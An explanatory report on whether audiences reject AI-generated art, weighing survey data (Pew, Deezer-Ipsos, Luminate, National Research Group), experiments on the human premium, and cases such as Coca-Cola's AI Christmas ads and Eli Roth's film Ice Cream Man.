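# Do audiences reject AI-generated art, and how is demand for it likely to change?

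## What it means for an audience to reject AI art

Generative AI models turn a written description, or prompt, into an image, song or film clip. Since the public gained easy access to them in 2022, artists, studios and platforms have argued about whether audiences want the results. The evidence seems mixed. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US adults how they would feel on learning that AI alone had made their favourite work of art, and more than 62% said they would like it less. But *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) found that buyers on a large stock-image marketplace readily chose AI images once the site allowed them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that nearly 57% of people who moved to the streaming service Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated song in their playlists.

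Much of the contradiction comes from the word "reject". Answering a hypothetical question about a beloved novel, licensing a picture for a web page and keeping a song in a playlist are different acts by different people. Some of the listeners probably didn't know the songs they kept were AI-generated. In a survey by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music.

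### Five kinds of rejection

| Kind of rejection | What the person does | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | Judges it wrong to make, sell or use the work | Questions about how ethical or acceptable it is |
| Lower rating | Likes the work less, or finds it less beautiful, creative or valuable | Scores for the same work under different labels |
| Stated intention to avoid | Says they would skip it, filter it out or stay at home | Survey questions about future behaviour |
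| Lower willingness to pay | Sets a lower ceiling on the price at which they would still buy | Hypothetical prices, or experiments with real money |
| Actual refusal | Does not buy, watch or listen | Records of sales, tickets and streams |

People can morally disapprove of AI art without refusing it. Suppose a listener thinks it is wrong for companies to train music generators on songs without the singers' permission. While she is cooking, her streaming service plays a quiet piano piece labeled as AI-generated. She sees the label and thinks less of the service, but she leaves the piece on because it suits the kitchen, skipping it would mean washing her hands, and her subscription costs the same either way. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she disapproves, even though the service would have recorded a full play.

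Micalizzi's *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* describes something similar in Italy, where a survey, interviews and an experiment with human and AI works found ethical concerns that people "often absorbed through use". Other people do act on their disapproval. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reprints a summary by de Mello and colleagues, who found that a rise of one standard deviation in a person's moral objection to AI predicted a 42% drop in their actual use of it. But that result is about using AI tools, and someone who would never use a chatbot may still listen to the piano piece.

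People who say they would skip AI-generated songs can still be willing to try one. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Deezer-Studie*, reports that 43% of streaming users would skip fully AI-generated songs and that 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers.

Ratings and payments can also diverge. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people tended to like a painting less when they learned that AI had made it. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people bought short computer games with real money, under a payment rule that made it in their interest to state the most they would pay. Telling them who had designed a game did not measurably change that amount. A minute of a computer game is very different from a painting, so the results do not directly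 conflict, but a lower rating does not necessarily mean a lost sale.

### Stated preference, revealed preference and the human premium

People's stated preferences are what they say they like, would avoid or would pay for. Their revealed preferences are what their choices show, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Moral disapproval of AI art and the intention to avoid it are stated preferences, while refusing to buy it is a revealed one. Willingness to pay is a revealed preference only if money changes hands.

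Both what people choose and what they say are evidence of their attitude to AI art, but people don't have to act on what they say. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found that the hypothetical prices people gave were on average 21% higher than what they would really pay, with a wider gap for expensive and specialty goods. Those studies predate the current generators, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much people might overstate the extra they would pay for human work.

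Choices are also imperfect evidence of rejection, because people can refuse AI work only if they know it is AI work. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures into human-made and AI-made and named a favourite. Among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% of the favourites were AI-made, and many of those respondents believed that a person had made the picture they chose. Their choices show that they liked the pictures, but not that they accept AI authorship. The same is true when people listen to an unlabelled AI song in a playlist.

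The human premium is the extra rating or payment a work gets because people believe a person made it, with the work itself held fixed. If one group scores a painting 6 out of 7 under a human artist's name, and a similar group scores the same painting 5.5 under an AI label, the premium is half a point. The simple comparison works only when researchers can put both labels on one object. Where people and machines have made different works and researchers want to label them truthfully, they need a subtraction:

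human premium = (human minus AI, makers named) − (human minus AI, makers hidden)

The second bracket comes from a blind test, in which people judge works without learning who or what made them, and it captures any difference in quality. The rest is the effect of knowing the maker. Buyers can therefore place a human premium on art and still prefer the AI work overall. For example, if they value the AI work a dollar more on its merits and pay 50 cents extra for a human name, they still value the AI work 50 cents more.

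### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted work

In a fully AI-generated work, a generative model produces the finished image, sound or footage, and human input is limited mainly to prompts and selection. In an AI-assisted work, people direct the work and make most of it, using generative tools for part of it. The line between the two is not sharp. For example, an illustrator who writes two hundred prompts, keeps one result and then repaints the hands is near the border.

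Audiences care how much a person contributes to art made with AI. Béchard and Kreiman asked whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. Only 13% said yes outright and 31% said no, while 42% said yes if the person gives the AI significant guidance. In Deezer's survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite musicians to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for them to use it in producing, mixing or mastering. Polls about "AI in music" that don't specify how it is used will therefore combine opinions about these two uses.

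The distinction also affects how to read experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's "human-designed" games came from people who typed instructions to an AI coding agent, so their study compares AI-assisted games with fully AI-generated ones. It doesn't show how buyers would treat a hand-coded game.

### Disliking the product and disliking the process

Some people dislike AI work because it looks or sounds worse. In August 2026 Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* when it switched to an animated segment that seemed slightly off, and he realised it was AI-generated. He told Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, that he found it "really off-putting". He was objecting to the product, but not only to how it looked, since he also felt the scene was "trying to emulate something as opposed to being it".

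Other people object to how the work was made, whatever it looks like. One objection is to training generators on artists' work without consent. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, considered a generator trained on a "consensual dataset" more ethical than one trained on stolen work. Another objection concerns jobs, and 69% of Deezer's respondents thought fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods. A third is the absence of a human maker. In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that audiences value art partly by reconstructing the effort, intention and insight behind it, and that they struggle to do this with AI work even when they find it attractive. Her theory draws on earlier experiments but has not itself been tested.

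Shoppers make the same distinction. A customer may pay more for free-range eggs without expecting a better omelette. *Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004) discusses this process/product distinction in the regulation of consumer choice.

An experiment by the neuroaesthetics researcher Ionela Bara and her colleagues suggests that people can object more to AI art on moral grounds without finding it less appealing. Bara describes the experiment in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. The researchers showed 100 people landscapes and portraits that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants first read a short account of how such a system learns from a large collection of art images and then responds to prompts. They judged the pictures less morally acceptable than the other participants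 did, especially where somebody stood to gain money or acclaim, but found them no less appealing. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in appeal.

Better models can overcome dislike of the product, because a viewer like Rampe will have nothing to notice once the animation stops looking off. Dislike of the process would remain, since even a flawless song would still come from a generator trained on unlicensed records. Better models also make the threat to jobs worse, because a client will replace a composer more readily with a good generator than with a bad one. Changing the process would answer these objections, whether by licensing the training data, paying the artists, or having people do more of the work.

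Even that might not be enough for some opponents. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the Marginal Revolution summary, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier abstract of the paper lists AI-generated art among the uses where most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. But people can be wrong about whether they will change their minds. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters who in 2022 called AI images hollow and denied that generating them was creation. Their attitudes to AI-assisted painting were most negative that year but had shifted dramatically by 2024.

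Better models can also stop people from acting on an objection they still hold. Listeners who cannot tell AI music from human music, and who see no disclosure label (a notice that AI made all or part of the work), will keep listening. Consumption can then rise without any change in disapproval.

### Final audiences and business buyers

Many people who pay for AI images want them to illustrate something else rather than for their own enjoyment. The customers of the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied are businesses, bloggers and journalists. A journalist writing about petrol prices might need a picture of a woman filling up a car. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar 2025), Goldberg gives the example of a business that wants an image for a pamphlet. These buyers want a picture that fits and that nobody has used before, since new images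 help a page rank in search results. The marketplace charges the same for human and AI images, so price does not affect the choice between them.

The site requires sellers to label AI images, so its buyers know what they are getting. Their purchases are good evidence that informed business buyers do not, as a group, refuse AI work. They are much weaker evidence about the readers of the article or the pamphlet, who may never see a label. The two kinds of demand are connected, because a publisher would have a reason to stop licensing AI pictures if readers noticed them and left. A café owner would have the same reason to stop playing AI background music if it drove customers away.

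Final audiences buy the work for itself, as bidders presumably did in early 2025, when Christie's auctioned a collection of AI-generated art for more than $700,000. The sale beat its estimates, while more than 6,000 artists protested that the models used to make the works had been trained on copyrighted images without consent. A headline about only the bidders or only the protesters would have given a misleading picture of how people reacted to AI art.

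### How the generators reached the public

Generators improved quickly after 2022, so the date of a test or a poll matters. Image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney came first. Their pictures filled social media and art forums during 2022, and that December the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied began to accept AI images. Generators of whole songs, such as Suno and Udio, came into wide use in 2024, and OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to paying users that December. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, which ran in the autumn of 2024, the median respondent could tell human from AI pictures 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

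Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported that, by July 2026, about half of the new tracks uploaded to Deezer were fully AI-generated. This figure measures supply, since tracks can be uploaded without anyone playing them. A month later, *Ice Cream Man* was in cinemas with AI footage, and Roth's admission that he had used it drew heavy criticism on social media.

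## What people say in surveys

In a 2025 survey, Béchard and Kreiman asked people to name a favourite work of art. The answers included *The Starry Night*, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *Gilmore Girls* and the music of Metallica. Béchard and Kreiman then asked people how they would feel if they learned that the work was "entirely created by artificial intelligence", with no human involved at any point. Of the respondents, 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

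A Tolkien reader may have loved the book for twenty years and know a good deal about Tolkien, and to answer she has to imagine that he never wrote it. Her answer shows how much she would mind losing the connection between a book she already loves and its author. It is weaker evidence of how she would react to an AI picture she had never seen. The sample was also small, with 150 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Even with a random sample of that size, the 62% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

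Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) used a better sample and asked a milder question. It surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. The survey asked roughly half the respondents to imagine seeing "a painting you really like" and later finding out that AI had made it. It asked the other half the same question about a song.

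| Reaction to learning that AI made it | Painting (2,505 people) | Song (2,518 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Like it more | 3% | 3% |
| No change | 48% | 58% |
| Like it less | 49% | 38% |

About half of Americans expected to think less of the painting, and most expected to feel the same about the song. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* also covers five other discoveries of AI use. People reacted worst to learning that a candidate had used AI to write a speech they liked, and 71% said they would think less of the candidate. For a news article written by AI, 56% said they would have less confidence in what they had learned from it. The song drew the fewest negative answers of the seven discoveries, fewer than a helpful customer service agent that turned out to be a chatbot.

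About two in three Americans want humans to make art and about three in four want humans to make entertainment, according to Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*. But someone can prefer human work in general without minding that a particular song is AI-generated. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey that asked 1,128 US adult citizens about AI's effect on creative culture, such as art, music, film and games. In that survey, 42% called the effect negative, 32% called it positive, 12% saw no real impact, and 14% didn't know.

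### Interest in AI-assisted media

Pew asked respondents about an imaginary painting they had already enjoyed. For studios and labels, it matters more whether AI use would put people off before they watch or listen. The entertainment data company Luminate has asked about this in a quarterly US survey since May 2025. It reports net interest, the share of people more interested in a work because of AI use minus the share less interested.

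Net interest in AI music, the share of people more interested minus the share less interested, fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% that November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) gives figures from the September wave with the same net score of -20%. In that wave, 24% were more interested and 44% less, leaving about a third who were neither. Film and television scored almost the same, with 24% more interested and 43% less.

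A seven-point fall in the net score could result from just three or four people in every hundred moving from "more interested" to "less interested", because each move lowers the first share and raises the second. Audrey Schomer, who wrote the Luminate report, told Michigan Public that the decline was marked by people who went from positive to negative. Luminate did not ask them why, but Schomer suggested musicians' campaigns against AI, fatigue with AI in daily life and worry about jobs as possible reasons.

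The market research firm National Research Group asked a similar question in November 2025. It asked 3,500 US entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 whether they would be more or less interested in a piece of media if they learned it had been "created, in part, by AI". The answers are from its *2026 In the Frame* (2026), and the last column here is the difference between the first and third.

| Medium | More interested | No impact, or no interest anyway | Less interested | Net interest |
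|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 26% | 46% | 28% | -2 |
| Film | 28% | 36% | 36% | -8 |
| TV or streaming series | 26% | 37% | 37% | -11 |
| YouTube or TikTok video | 23% | 43% | 34% | -11 |
| Novel or comic book | 18% | 45% | 37% | -19 |
| Album | 15% | 45% | 40% | -25 |
| Podcast | 15% | 43% | 42% | -27 |

The middle column combines podcast listeners who don't care about AI with people who never listen to podcasts. The share of actual listeners who would be put off may therefore be higher than 42%.

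Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (July 2026) also found that people were most accepting of AI in games. Forty percent of respondents said AI-made characters, environments or dialogue would make them neither more nor less interested in a game. About a third were neutral about AI in other media, and respondents were most opposed to AI-written news.

Films did well in National Research Group's table, but Béchard and Kreiman's respondents rated podcasts, TV shows and films as the least acceptable things for AI to create. More than a third accepted digital art, and nearly as many accepted poetry and fiction. The wording may explain the difference. People asked about a film made "in part" by AI can imagine AI improving the special effects, whereas people asked what AI itself may create are more likely to imagine a film with no actors.

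### How different audiences produce the same net score

A producer can learn little about an audience from a net score of -20. Two invented towns, each with a hundred regular cinema-goers, illustrate this when compared with two of the real results.

| Audience | More interested | No difference | Less interested | Net interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (invented) | 40 | 0 | 60 | -20 |
| Town B (invented) | 5 | 70 | 25 | -20 |
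| Luminate, music, September 2025 | 24 | 32 | 44 | -20 |
| National Research Group, novel or comic book | 18 | 45 | 37 | -19 |

Suppose the cinema in each town announces that its next film contains AI footage, and everyone who is less interested stays at home while everyone else comes as usual. Town A's cinema loses 60 customers and Town B's loses 25, although the two towns have the same net score. If each cinema then starts a monthly night of AI films for enthusiasts, Town A has 40 likely customers and Town B has five. A studio with an expensive film for a general audience would do better in Town B, and a small producer of AI films would do better in Town A.

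The two real audiences lie between these extremes, with Luminate's music listeners more divided than National Research Group's readers.

### Two years of answers about AI music

Deezer commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to run two surveys about AI music. Each covered 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. For the first, Ipsos questioned adults aged 18 to 65 online from 6 to 10 October 2025, with quotas to match each country's population. Deezer published the second in November 2026. In the table, "users" means the roughly 6,700 respondents in each survey who stream music.

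| Answer about fully AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services should clearly label it | 80% | 80% |
| Want to know if a service recommends it (users) | 73% | 72% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity (users) | 66% | 61% |
| Would like to filter it out (users) | 45% | 41% |
| Would skip it without listening (users) | 40% | 43% |
| Should stay out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |
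| Threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |

Support for labels was the most popular answer in both years, holding steady at 80%. According to Wendel's account of the 2026 results, that figure also covers labels on AI-assisted music. People can support labels without disliking the music, since a respondent gives up nothing by supporting them and a fan of AI songs could use them to find more.

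Some people who want AI songs kept out of the main charts would still give them a chart of their own. In Schwarzkopp's German figures, 33% wanted no chart place for fully AI-generated songs, 27% wanted separate AI charts, 24% would allow them in the main charts with a clear label, and 6% would list them on equal terms. The first two groups, who would keep these songs out of the main charts, add up to 60%, the same share as across all eight countries.

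More users said they would skip AI music and fewer were curious about it, but fewer also wanted to filter it out. Worry about musicians' livelihoods was already so common in 2025 that it could not have grown much.

### The United States and Brazil

Opinion in the United States changed sharply, though the eight-country average doesn't show it. The share of Americans who called AI a valuable tool for helping musicians create fell by 17 points, to 37%. The share who thought AI would lead to a loss of creativity rose by four points, to 69%. The share who expected AI to play a significant role in making music fell by 11 points, to 51%. This last figure measures what people predict rather than what they approve of, so part of the American change may be doubt that AI will matter much in music.

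Americans were unusually favourable in 2025, when 54% saw AI as a valuable tool. After the fall they were close to the eight-country figure of 35%, so the United States now looks typical rather than especially hostile. The fall in US net interest that Luminate measured mostly came earlier, between May and November 2025, so it is consistent with Deezer's figures but cannot confirm them.

Brazilians remained much more positive, with 61% calling AI a valuable tool. They were also the most likely to believe they had heard fully AI-generated music (63%, up from 46%). Some of their lead may arise because people in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The French were the most worried about creativity (76%) and the most in favor of labels, with 88% wanting them on fully AI-generated music and 90% on AI-assisted music. In Japan, 46% said they had never listened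 to fully AI-generated music, compared with 32% overall.

### Differences by age

In Luminate's July 2026 results, attitudes to AI entertainment differed sharply among young people. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 were net positive about AI-assisted work in every medium, while people aged 18 to 24 were far more negative. The gap between the two groups was 58 points for both AI-scripted films and television and AI-generated social media content. Net interest stayed close to zero from the mid-twenties to the early fifties, and people aged 55 and over were the most negative.

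An 18-year-old and a 17-year-old grew up with much the same technology, so familiarity can hardly explain a gap that wide. Worry about jobs might explain it, since people in their early twenties are looking for their first ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Gen Z, born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, was the most pessimistic about AI's effect on employment. Young people have also become less enthusiastic about AI in general. In a Gallup survey covered by Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share of Gen Z respondents who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%.

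Pew's results agree with Luminate's about young adults but not about older people. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. (Reactions to the painting also varied by race and ethnicity: 54% of White adults, 49% of Asian adults, 40% of Hispanic adults and 34% of Black adults would like it less.)

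Part of the disagreement may arise because a net score subtracts the share of people who are less interested from the share who are more interested. If two of a hundred pensioners were more interested in AI films and 40 were less interested, their net score would be -38. If 30 of a hundred people in their twenties were more interested and 55 were less interested, theirs would be -25. The younger group would have the higher score despite having more objectors, because it would also have far more fans. Hardly anyone in Pew's survey said that AI would make them like a work more, so its results mostly reflect the number of objectors.

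The questions also differ. A retired man might not mind learning that AI painted a picture he has already enjoyed, yet see no reason to go out and watch an AI film. Whatever the cause, whether older people appear most opposed to AI art depends heavily on the question asked.

### Which tasks people accept

People's answers vary more with the task AI performs than with the medium. National Research Group asked 3,500 Americans about each of twelve possible uses of generative AI in films and television.

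| Use in films and television | Acceptable | Unsure | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating special effects | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Colour-correcting or enhancing footage | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Creating stunt doubles | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Making posters, trailers or other marketing | 51% | 13% | 37% |
| Creating extras for crowd scenes | 51% | 12% | 36% |
| Designing costumes, sets or props | 50% | 13% | 37% |
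| Generating background music | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| Editing a script that a human wrote | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| De-aging or altering an actor's face | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Replicating a dead actor's or celebrity's voice | 35% | 14% | 51% |
| Writing the script from scratch | 29% | 14% | 58% |
| Playing a main character | 24% | 13% | 64% |

Support for using AI is 20 points lower for writing a script than for editing one, although both are a writer's work. People seem to mind AI less when it improves something a person has begun than when it starts from nothing. Concern about jobs cannot explain the whole pattern, because about half of respondents accepted AI extras and stunt doubles, which would replace working performers just as an AI lead would. But a lead actor is also the person the audience has come to see. Asked when AI actors would match human performances, 56% of respondents said "never"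 and 7% said they already did.

At most 26% of respondents reject all twelve uses in the table, because the rest accept special effects. By the same reasoning, at most 24% accept all twelve. At least half therefore fall in between, and a yes-or-no question about "AI in films" would force them to choose a side.

Music shows a similar pattern. In Germany, 57% of Deezer's respondents found it unacceptable for their favourite acts to use a voice that isn't their own, while 43% accepted AI in production tasks such as mixing or mastering. In 2025, 46% of Luminate's US listeners were uncomfortable with an original song performed by an AI voice, more than for any other use in the survey, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. They were more comfortable with AI-generated lyrics, which 37% of teenagers had no problem with. Luminate's *AI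 & Media* (2026) again found the most discomfort where AI generates the whole work or replaces a human performance.

Surveys about advertising show the same ordering, though less is at stake for art. A Gallup poll with Bentley University found that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents disapproved of using AI to create people or voices in advertisements. In the UK, YouGov surveyed 2,012 adults in July 2026 for *Half of Britons have seen AI generated actors in ads* and found that 44% accepted AI performers as background characters, while 38% accepted them for entertainment or storytelling.

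### Using AI and approving of AI art

So far, people have used AI tools more without becoming more approving of AI art. In the countries Deezer surveyed, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times rose from 72% to 84% in a year, and weekly use rose by 13 points to 49%. Over the same year, curiosity about AI music fell and opposition to including it in the charts grew. In Germany, half of respondents believed they had heard fully AI-generated music, up from 36%, but only 33% expected it to become popular, down from 46%. Quinnipiac also found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably.

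These trends don't prove that using AI makes people dislike AI art. Regular users could be more favourable than everyone else in both years while both groups became more negative. New users may also differ from early ones. Someone who starts using a chatbot because her employer requires it may be less enthusiastic than someone who signed up for fun. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations.

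Cheng describes a generation that has embraced AI tools but often opposes AI in cinema. The same person can hold both attitudes. A student can ask a chatbot to tidy her essay and still want the films she watches to be written by a person.

### Limits of attitude surveys

All of these answers are stated preferences, and most are predictions of how the respondent would feel about a hypothetical work. The pollster has also drawn the respondent's attention to AI alone, whereas someone choosing a film would also think about the cast, the price and what their friends want to see.

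The answers also rarely show how strongly people feel. In National Research Group's survey, 36% said they would be less interested in a film made partly with AI, which is compatible with either a small or a large fall in attendance. If everyone had a 90% chance of seeing the film, and AI lowered that to 80% for the less interested group, attendance would fall by 4%. If that whole group stayed away, it would fall by 36%.

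Survey questions can prompt a worry that people would not have raised themselves. When the Pew survey asked about creativity, 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively. Pew also asked 1,515 people who considered AI's risks high to give their main reason in their own words. Only 4% named harm to education, art or artists, and 1% said it hurts creativity. People may sincerely agree that AI music threatens musicians' livelihoods without having thought much about it before Ipsos asked.

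The order of questions also matters. Deezer's 2025 survey opened with a listening test in which 97% of respondents failed to tell AI music from human music, and Wendel reports that 52% felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell the difference. That experience may have made respondents more supportive of labeling AI music.

Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. Quotas can give such a panel the right mix of ages and regions, but they can't ensure that its members feel the same about technology as people who never join. Pew recruits its panel at random, which avoids most of this problem. Like the opt-in polls, Pew finds that many more people are put off by AI than attracted to it, so those polls are probably right about the direction, though their exact percentages are less reliable.

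Sponsors can influence a survey's questions and which answers reach the headlines. Deezer has built its own tool for detecting AI music and applied for two patents on it. The company also announced a switch that excludes fully AI-generated music from searches (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). It published its second survey a month later, and Reuters reported the switch and the survey together (Terroy 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). A finding that listeners want transparency helps to sell a service that offers it. Still, Deezer also published results that don't suit its marketing, including the fall in the share of users who want a filter.

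## Vocal opponents and the wider public

Companies that use AI often say their critics are a loud minority. In 2025, Coca-Cola used AI to remake its 1995 Christmas advertisement for the second year running. Coca-Cola executive Islam ElDessouky told Food Dive that the complaints were "noise" and that "the masses" respond to the story without looking into the technology behind it. Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, argued that the work was worth continuing if most consumers saw it positively, The Grocer reported.

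This argument combines the claim that few people complain with the claim that those who stay silent don't mind. But few people may complain even when many mind. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement. Ten of them complain online, 350 dislike the use of AI but say nothing, and 640 don't care. Only 1% of the audience complained, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the other 99% didn't mind.

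### Who objects and what they object to

Many of the public critics work in trades that AI affects. Advertising professionals and artists criticised Coca-Cola's 2024 advertisement on LinkedIn and X, according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*. Not all of them fear for their jobs. The video editor Sam Gavin wrote of the 2025 version that he wasn't particularly worried about AI taking everyone's work, because all it did was make brands "look cheap". The Straits Times' *Why the backlash against ‘soulless’ AI movies misses the point* (2026) describes complaints about awkward dialogue and lifeless characters in two AI films released for Singapore's National Day.

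Fans and reviewers often begin by criticizing visible mistakes, but some object to the use of AI itself. *How Ice Cream Man proves AI is antithetical to horror and cinema* (2026), an essay on the horror fan site 1428 Elm, argues that limitations are a virtue in horror, since some of the genre's most inventive films were made with very little money. On that view, a director who uses AI to generate a scene he couldn't afford to shoot skips the inventive work that makes horror good.

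Supporters of AI art can be vocal too. In early December 2026, a surreal AI short by the YouTube creator GLUMLOT spread on X. *This Specific AI Video Is Tearing Society Apart* (Landymore, 2026) collected the arguments about it. Admirers said that nobody could have made it without AI or a huge budget. Opponents said there was no intention behind the images, and one asked which film the AI had stolen its look from. One person who liked the video and wanted to defend AI art still sided with the critics, calling it "mimicry without substance".

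### What online reaction can measure

Comments on Coca-Cola's social media in 2025 were almost entirely negative, according to Creative Bloq's *What brands can learn from Coca-Cola's terrible AI Christmas ad*. Online conversation as a whole was much more mixed. Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* reports that the media intelligence firm CARMA classed 32% of it as negative and 10.2% as positive, which leaves more than half as neither. The negative share had hardly changed from 31.4% before the advertisement appeared, but the positive share had fallen from 23.8%.

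People with no strong opinion may mention an advertisement in passing, but they rarely comment on it directly, so a company that reads only the comments on its own posts will see more hostility than exists elsewhere. Classifying posts by sentiment is also error-prone. Some critics called Pepsi the "artists' soda", and a classifier could easily mistake that joke for praise of Pepsi rather than criticism of Coca-Cola.

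Frequent posters also write most of what everyone else reads. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of US adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults. A small part of a large audience can therefore produce a great deal of reaction. Creative Bloq's *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* reports that the software company Sprout Social counted 38,752 messages about the 2025 advertisement, which made it the most discussed Christmas campaign on social media. If ten million people had seen it and only 3% had disliked it, that would be 300,000 people, more than seven for every message.

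It is harder to learn how many objectors change what they buy, because a message count doesn't separate people who switched to Pepsi from people who made a joke and bought a Coke the next day. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and that loyal ones are more likely to complain first. If he was right, some of the loudest critics still want to be customers, while other customers have left without complaining.

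### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

System1, a company that sells advertising tests, showed Coca-Cola's 2024 advertisement to a panel of viewers without telling them that AI had made it. It scored 5.9 stars, System1's highest rating. The only negative emotion reported was contempt, from 3% of viewers, one of whom wrote that the advertisement looked AI-generated. The 2025 version also scored 5.9. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* says that a few viewers criticised the AI but that the vast majority took the film as a charming animated advertisement about woodland animals.

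These tests are good evidence that most viewers enjoyed the advertisements, but weaker evidence that viewers don't care about AI, because many may not have known it was used. The 2024 advertisement showed a small, easily missed notice for a few seconds. The Grocer says that the 2025 version also carried an on-screen label, but System1 concludes that Coca-Cola was wise not to mention AI in it. Perhaps System1 tested a version without the label, or hardly anyone noticed it.

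The scores also cannot show whether using AI hurt Coca-Cola. The original 1995 advertisement also scored 5.9 when System1 tested it in 2023. Because that is the top of the scale, a new version by human animators could not have scored higher even if viewers had liked it more. Some viewers may have mistaken the 2024 remake for the original, and nostalgia for the red lorries would have helped any version. Finally, System1's star ratings predict sales from viewers' emotions and do not measure actual purchases.

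System1 has a commercial interest in the idea that its panels reflect public opinion better than social media does. But one of its executives, Vanessa Chin, told MediaPost that Coca-Cola could have avoided the backlash by using the original campaign instead of the AI remake. A second research firm, Kantar, tested both AI advertisements by analysing viewers' facial expressions. Research Live's *Effective creative principles remain the same whether or not ads use AI* reports Kantar's conclusion that good storytelling remains the key to an effective advertisement, with or without AI.

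The subject of an advertisement may also affect how people react to AI in it. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) contrasts the mockery of the 2025 advertisement with the warm reception of Create Real Magic, an AI platform Coca-Cola launched in 2023. The researchers argue that the use of AI should match an advertisement's intent and theme. Gallup found that consumers seem willing to accept AI as a creative tool but are less comfortable when it replaces people's images and voices. Coca-Cola's 2025 advertisement mostly replaced the AI-generated people of its 2024 one with animals, which may have removed one of the things that bother ordinary viewers most.

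### *Ice Cream Man*

After the trailer for Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* appeared in 2026, some viewers thought certain shots looked AI-generated. Roth denied using generative AI, and more posts followed. On 5 August, days before the American release, *Eli Roth Confirms 'Ice Cream Man' Contains Generative AI* (Welch, 2026) reported Roth's admission that he "misspoke". He said he had used AI in a very small portion of a few scenes.

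The film, which cost $5.5 million before marketing, then took barely $2 million in its opening weekend and finished eighth, according to 1428 Elm's *Eli Roth's Ice Cream Man flops at the box office* (2026). This result is consistent with audiences punishing the use of AI, but doesn't prove it.

But critics had already panned the film before Roth's admission, as Piwoński (2026) noted in *Eli Roth najpierw zaprzeczał, teraz się przyznał*. PCGURU's *Először tagadta, majd beismerte Eli Roth, hogy AI segített A jégrémes elkészítésében* gives its early scores as 32% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes and 41 out of 100 on Metacritic. Even 1428 Elm, which dislikes the use of AI, blames the film's failure mainly on its quality and also on its marketing. Roth's denial makes the case harder to interpret, because some of the anger was about his honesty.

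In National Research Group's survey, 36% said they would be less interested in a film made partly with AI. If all of them had stayed away because of the AI, the film would have opened to about $3.1 million without it. If only one in nine had, it would have opened to about $2.1 million. The actual takings are consistent with either possibility, and there is no hand-drawn version of the film to compare them with.

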